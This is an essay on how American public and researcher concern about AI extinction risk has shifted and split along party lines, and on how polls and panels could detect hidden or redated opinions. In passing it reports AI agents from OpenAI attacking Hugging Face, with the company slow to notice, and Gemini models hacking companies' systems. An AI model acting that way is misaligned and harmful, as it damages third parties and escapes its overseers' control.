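Concern about AI risk has begun to turn partisan. In 2023 Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

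Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) shows that a national average can hide opposite shifts in the two parties. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46%.

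Each party's supporters seem to have followed leaders and commentators they trusted rather than reacting directly to the incidents, which should have made both parties more worried. The surveys are mostly anonymous, so people probably changed what they believe and not just what they say in public. Some of the change also came before the incidents. In March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried about a technology ending the human race, though the question did not mention AI.

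The partisan split is smaller on extinction than on AI in general, at least in some polls. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on the Politico poll, in which 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. In the Rutgers survey, majorities in both parties support strict regulation. Many Republicans therefore still worry about AI, though they may not know how many others in their party do too.

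A deeper partisan split would make concern more secure in one party and weaker in the other. Expressed concern could settle at a different level in each party, and a collapse among Republicans would not necessarily spread to Democrats, who would take their cues from one another. Official policy would then change with the party in power, as it did between the Bletchley and Paris AI summits.

### The critics, and hidden doubt

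Philip Ball, a science writer, thinks the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. On his account, companies drew on old tales about intelligent machines and promoted a myth of brilliant men who alone understand their inventions, and journalists then treated those men as the obvious experts on the danger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, leaves open what the executives believe but argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them either way. She notes that this talk came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

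Ball is right that working on a technology doesn't make someone an authority on its effect on civilisation. If people are worried mainly because insiders are, their concern is what Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade, and a change of tone at a few companies could undo it. But 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which would be surprising if the public had accepted the industry's story. People may still find a warning more credible when it seems to go against the speaker's interest. About half the respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

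Lennard argues that fear of extinction distracts people from other complaints. If so, opposition to data centres should have weakened after September, but about two-thirds of Americans still opposed them in October. She also mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which is some evidence against the theory that the warnings were a sales pitch, though not against her own argument.

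Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that he was less worried about superintelligent machines in the near term than about mediocre, unreliable AI in wide use. He has also argued for strict regulation. He would therefore be classed as unconcerned in a poll only about extinction, but as worried in a poll about regulation.

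Kuran's theory also applies to people who doubt the danger. If worry is now the respectable view in some places, people there may be hiding doubt. An engineer whose chief executive has called for a slowdown, or a Democratic politician, might think the danger is exaggerated but not say so. Ball and Lennard published their criticism in well-known magazines with no apparent penalty, so doubt is hardly taboo in journalism. Nobody has measured how much doubt there is inside AI companies or in politics.

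### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The simplest test for preference falsification is to randomly assign people to answer the same question either anonymously online or aloud to an interviewer. If more people express worry aloud, some are probably feigning it, and if fewer do, some are probably hiding it. Comparing Quinnipiac's telephone poll with YouGov's online one can't show whether either is happening because the questions differ.

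A list experiment, the method used in the Saudi study to check for hidden views on women's employment, gives respondents stronger protection but requires many more of them. With 2,000 respondents in two equal groups and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. With 300 employees of an AI company, it would be about 23 points, which is too large to be useful.

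A coin works better for a group that small. Each employee flips one in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from the employee's own view. If 65% say yes, about 50 of those 65 points come from the coin, so the true figure is about 15 out of the remaining 50, or 30%. With 300 people, the margin of error is about 11 points. An AI company could do this in an afternoon and repeat it after any change in what its executives say.

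Pollsters should also ask people to guess how many others are worried, because Kuran's model depends on that guess and none of these polls includes it. Researchers could also adapt the Pittsburgh experiment. They would tell some participants how common concern about AI is, tell others about METR's findings on the agents, and offer everyone the chance to support a campaign for slower development, either privately or in view of their neighbours. Learning other people's opinions should mainly change the public choices, while learning METR's findings should change both public and private ones.

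Following the same people over time would show who changed and when. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that the centre questioned 1,320 adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July 2026. Of these, 1,241 had also taken part in its previous survey that February and March, so the centre can evidently reach the same people again. Repeating the AI questions would show whether they became more worried after September. Researchers could also compare their summer answers with what they later remember having thought.

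## How the history of AI risk concern is being written

Kuran's theory predicts that people who worry about AI now will remember their worry as starting earlier than it did, that histories will make the rise in concern look inevitable, and that most people will forget how strong scepticism used to be. If concern later collapses, the theory predicts that people will deny ever having worried and that historians will wonder how anyone believed AI was dangerous.

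Anyone can check these predictions, because researchers have answered nearly the same questions about AI since 2016, and much of the public argument took place in dated posts and articles.

### What researchers said at the time

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Yudkowsky used the first, a survey of 352 researchers, in his fire alarm essay, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the survey's main results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports some figures from the 2024 survey.

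| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5% |
| 2022 | The same | Median 5%; 48% of researchers gave it at least 10% |
| 2023 | The same | Median 5%; 38% gave it at least 10% |
| 2024 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Over half gave it at least 10% |

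The 2024 figure is not directly comparable with the others. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or loss of power in 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording, so the rise by 2024 may have been small.

ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the typical researcher's estimate of the risk did not change, and the share of very worried researchers fell. Historians who write that AI researchers became alarmed in 2023 would therefore be wrong about the typical researcher. Grace and colleagues had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but found that this made no notable difference to the answers. Only 15% of the people they invited took part, and worried researchers may have been keener to reply. That would distort the level of concern measured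 in each survey more than the change between surveys.

The clearest change came earlier than journalists usually date it. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 48% in 2016 to close to 70% in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. It was 70% in the 2023 survey and 72% in 2024.

The same surveys show how strong scepticism was. In 2023, 38% of researchers said that faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% said slower progress would, and the rest preferred the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two questions differ, and the 2023 one offered no option to stop. But some of the researchers who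 want a slowdown today probably did not want one three years ago, and they could easily forget that they didn't.

Some 55% of researchers in 2023 also thought that people's concerns about AI risk were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, yet 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Those figures add up to 113%, so if the people who answered each question were typical, at least one researcher in eight held both views. These researchers could later say truthfully that they already thought in 2023 that AI might end humanity, and leave out that they had put other people's concerns down largely to misunderstanding.

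Older records are more dismissive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, said they had surveyed experts because some people were concerned about superintelligent machines while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The same year, the expert panel that wrote the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The title of Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, suggests that the project's theme has since changed. The 2016 report may well have been right about 2016, since a danger decades away would not have been "imminent".

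### Two public statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Its introduction says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this and to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously.

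Kuran's model implies that someone who thinks others are hiding their concern should do almost exactly that. The organisers had an interest in believing that others were hiding concern, but the AI Impacts surveys also suggest it. Researchers' estimates of the risk stayed flat while far more of them spoke up, so much of the change in 2023 looks like people voicing concern they already had.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asked for much more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed both statements. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the first but had not signed the second when it came out.

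Someone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI can fairly claim to have been worried about extinction then. But historians shouldn't take the signature as evidence that the person wanted AI development to stop. A signer who now supports a slowdown could easily remember signing as a call to stop.

### When did concern become mainstream?

Writers disagree about whether and when concern about AI risk became mainstream. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) says that doomers, as critics call people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, went mainstream "practically overnight" in 2022. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) described extinction as a subject that everyone in AI had discussed a few years before and then dropped. Fortune (10 September 2026) called Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the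 first time an AI warning had truly gone mainstream. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (November 2026) wrote that very few people outside a small community took the warnings seriously, and that the audience at a technology critic's book talk laughed when he raised the subject.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "mainstream", which can refer to headlines, conversation or what people believe, and these don't change together. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Five months after the survey, the Centre was asking why nobody talked about it.

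Most accounts from September 2026 begin with Coxon. *The AI Tipping Point*, a Time cover story (Perrigo, 2026), credits Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) starts with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and a podcaster's analysis of it that went viral in August. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, also points to the attack, and complains that OpenAI had in some cases taken weeks to notice what its agents were doing. A month later, Ball suggested that Coxon's posts were perhaps a final straw after growing unease about the speed of AI and its effects on people's lives.

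None of these explanations is unreasonable, and the attack did come before the surge in attention. But "final straw" implies that concern had been building up, which can make the surge look inevitable. Ball's version fits the polls, which showed general unease about AI rising before the summer. It fits talk of extinction less well. The Centre had just described that talk as over, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published before the surge, said that protests against superintelligence could rally only a limited number of people.

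So far, though, the accounts don't bear out Kuran's prediction about inevitability. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why this warning succeeded when so many others had failed, and Ball asks much the same. Both still treat the shift as a puzzle. This is only slight evidence against the theory, since Kuran expected people to remember a revolution's suddenness for a while, and most East Germans still admitted their surprise four months after the Wall fell. Accounts written in 2030 will be a better test.

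Those later writers will also have to separate the date of an event from the date the public heard of it. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the news in order. Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. In a timeline arranged by when things happened, the hack would appear four months before Coxon resigned and look like one of the causes. It can't have contributed to the public reaction to his resignation, because the public didn't know about it.

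Whether the shift would have happened without Coxon is harder to settle. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, wrote of historical leaders, "In default of Napoleon, another would have been found." Kuran rejects this because nobody can guarantee that the right person will appear when a society is ready. Engels's view has some support here, since Thompson had been interviewing people about runaway AI for weeks when the news broke, and OpenAI's head of research published his own concerns in the same week. If Coxon had stayed, another insider might have set off a similar reaction by Christmas, or the moment might have passed, as it had in 2023.

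### People who say they changed their minds

Some of the most prominent people worried about AI acknowledge that their views changed, instead of claiming to have held them all along. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His account fits a 2015 New Yorker article that quoted him as expecting human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had revised their forecasts from decades or even centuries to possibly a few years.

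These are real counterexamples, but both men had unusual reasons to be candid about changing their minds. They had long public records, and a convert is often more persuasive than a lifelong believer, so admitting the change strengthened their warnings. A middle manager who laughed at the subject in 2022 has neither reason to admit it.

Other people's claims to early concern are true. Alexander points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic discusses strategy with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. In a 2017 podcast, he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His concern predates his company by years, but a historian should date it separately from his call for a slowdown, which came in September 2026.

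Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term". Christiano had earlier put the odds of doom at 50/50 shortly after AI reached human level, so he seems to have changed his mind mainly about how soon the danger will come. A careless reader could mistake his recent statement for a conversion to concern about AI risk.

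It can be hard to say when one's own concern began. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from 2026, the writer recalls finding an essay by Yudkowsky frightening and intellectually convincing in 2022. Until the agents attacked Hugging Face, though, the writer doubted deep down that such a disaster was plausible within a few years. If a pollster asks this person in 2030 when they became concerned, 2022 and 2026 would both be honest answers. Many people could redate their concern in this way without misremembering anything, by choosing the more flattering definition of "concerned".

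### If concern collapses

Talk of extinction had already faded once before 2026. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* presents that change as a move from doom to realism. Like the Centre's article, it openly states that the fear had been widespread. But both articles describe what people in general had thought, which carries no risk for the writer. The theory predicts denial when people describe their own past views.

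Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, suggests what the history would look like after a collapse in concern. He lists failed predictions of doom, such as the warnings after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was heading for nuclear war. Mueller can name Morgenthau because Morgenthau published his view, but the many readers who agreed left no record and could later tell themselves that they had never believed it.

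Writers can make any new warning look foolish by listing past warnings that proved wrong, or wise by listing ones that were ignored, like those about Hitler in the 1930s. Concern about AI might also collapse because precautions worked. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and many people now remember it as a hoax.

### Asking the same people twice

The best test of redating is to ask a panel the same question twice, at different times, and then ask its members to recall their first answer. Suppose 40% are concerned about AI risk the first time and 70% the second, and 60% then say they were concerned the first time. Assume that nobody stopped being concerned and that everyone except the converts remembers correctly.

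| First answer | Second answer | Share of panel | Say they were concerned the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Concerned | 40% | 40% |
| Not concerned | Concerned | 30% | 20% |
| Not concerned | Not concerned | 30% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 60% |

The converts are 30% of the panel. The people who were concerned all along account for 40 of the 60 points of recalled concern, so the other 20 must come from converts. Two-thirds of the converts have therefore redated their view. In general, if A is the share concerned at first, B the share concerned now and M the share who recall having been concerned,

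share of converts who redate = (M − A) / (B − A)

The answer depends on the assumptions. If 5% of the panel had stopped being concerned but remembered their earlier concern correctly, converts would have to make up 35% of the panel for concern to reach 70%, and the share of converts who redated their concern would be 20/35, or 57%. If instead 3% of the panel had never been concerned but wrongly said they had, the share would be 17/30, also 57%. Pollsters who question different people each time have to guess at such numbers, but researchers with a panel can look up each convert's first answer and count.

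They would need to allow for people who waver between answers without changing their minds, as some of Lowenthal and Loewenstein's voters may have. Asking some members twice within a few weeks would show how common this is.

Researchers could help separate lying from misremembering by reminding a random half of the panel, before the recall question, that their original answers are on file. Suppose that among people who changed their minds, 67% of those not reminded claim they already held their current view at the first survey, compared with 50% of those reminded. Some of the people making this claim probably knew it was false, although the reminder may also have made people try harder to remember. Researchers should also ask everyone what share of the public was worried at the time of the first survey, to find out whether people who misdate their own opinion also misdate everyone else's.

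If concern fell instead, the same panel could measure denial. Suppose concern dropped from 70% to 40%, and only 50% recalled having been concerned. Under corresponding assumptions, two-thirds of those who were no longer concerned would be denying that they had been.

### Could an existing panel do this?

Measuring how many people redate their concern about AI requires a panel that recorded their earlier answers. The Annenberg survey could recontact the 1,241 people who answered in both early and mid-2026. If 30% of them had become concerned since, that would be about 370 people, and the margin of error on the share who redated their concern would be about five points. But the autumn polls suggest a much smaller shift. If only 5% had become concerned, that would be about 60 people, and the margin would be about 12 points.

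The Pew Research Center may be better placed to study an earlier shift, the 14-point jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023. It asks a standing panel about AI in daily life, so it should have answers from some of the same people before and after the jump, but its question doesn't mention catastrophe. YouGov's does, and YouGov also draws on people who have signed up for its surveys. If it could find even a tenth of the 20,810 Americans who answered in April 2023, it would have a panel of about 2,000. People who stay on a panel for years may be unusually interested in the news, and could remember their past opinions better than most.

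*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) matched 89 people's answers from before and after an event at Harvard, showing that this is practical on a small scale. It would tell us little about redating, because the audience was already alarmed. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of power was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

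The AI Impacts surveys are the obvious starting point for studying researchers themselves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all its questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022. But each survey invites people who have recently published, so the series tracks the field rather than individuals. Some researchers have probably answered more than once. If AI Impacts can still match their answers, and the researchers consent, it could now ask them what they remember saying.

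### What historians should save

Tocqueville could rely on papers from before 1789 because officials had kept them. Much of the record on AI consists of social media posts, which their authors can delete, and web pages that organisations keep updating. Archivists should save dated copies of the statements with their lists of signatories, including names later added or removed.

They should also save individual survey answers and the exact questions, since summaries lose the dates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites AI Impacts for a median forecast of 2061 for AI exceeding human performance. That matches the 2016 survey, but by 2023 the forecast had moved to 2047. A reader who relied on the paper would think researchers in 2025 expected this to happen much later than they did.

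Internal company documents are most important as evidence about the people who have the most to explain. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report that Page Hedley, a policy adviser, gave OpenAI executives a presentation in about 2017 on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race. The slides are evidence of what Hedley thought then. Hedley described the executives' response from memory years later, so historians should give that account less weight unless notes from the meeting support it.

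Kuran adds that revolutionaries' memoirs tend to hide selfish motives and stress devotion to the common good. Records of pay and shares would help historians check such claims. For example, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. That refusal is better evidence of his sincerity than any account he could write 20 years later.

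The sceptics' records are the most likely to disappear. Researchers who now worry about AI have little reason to keep the emails in which they made fun of AI risk, or the reviews in which they turned down papers and grant applications about it. Universities and funders could ask for those files now, while many of the researchers still remember where they are.
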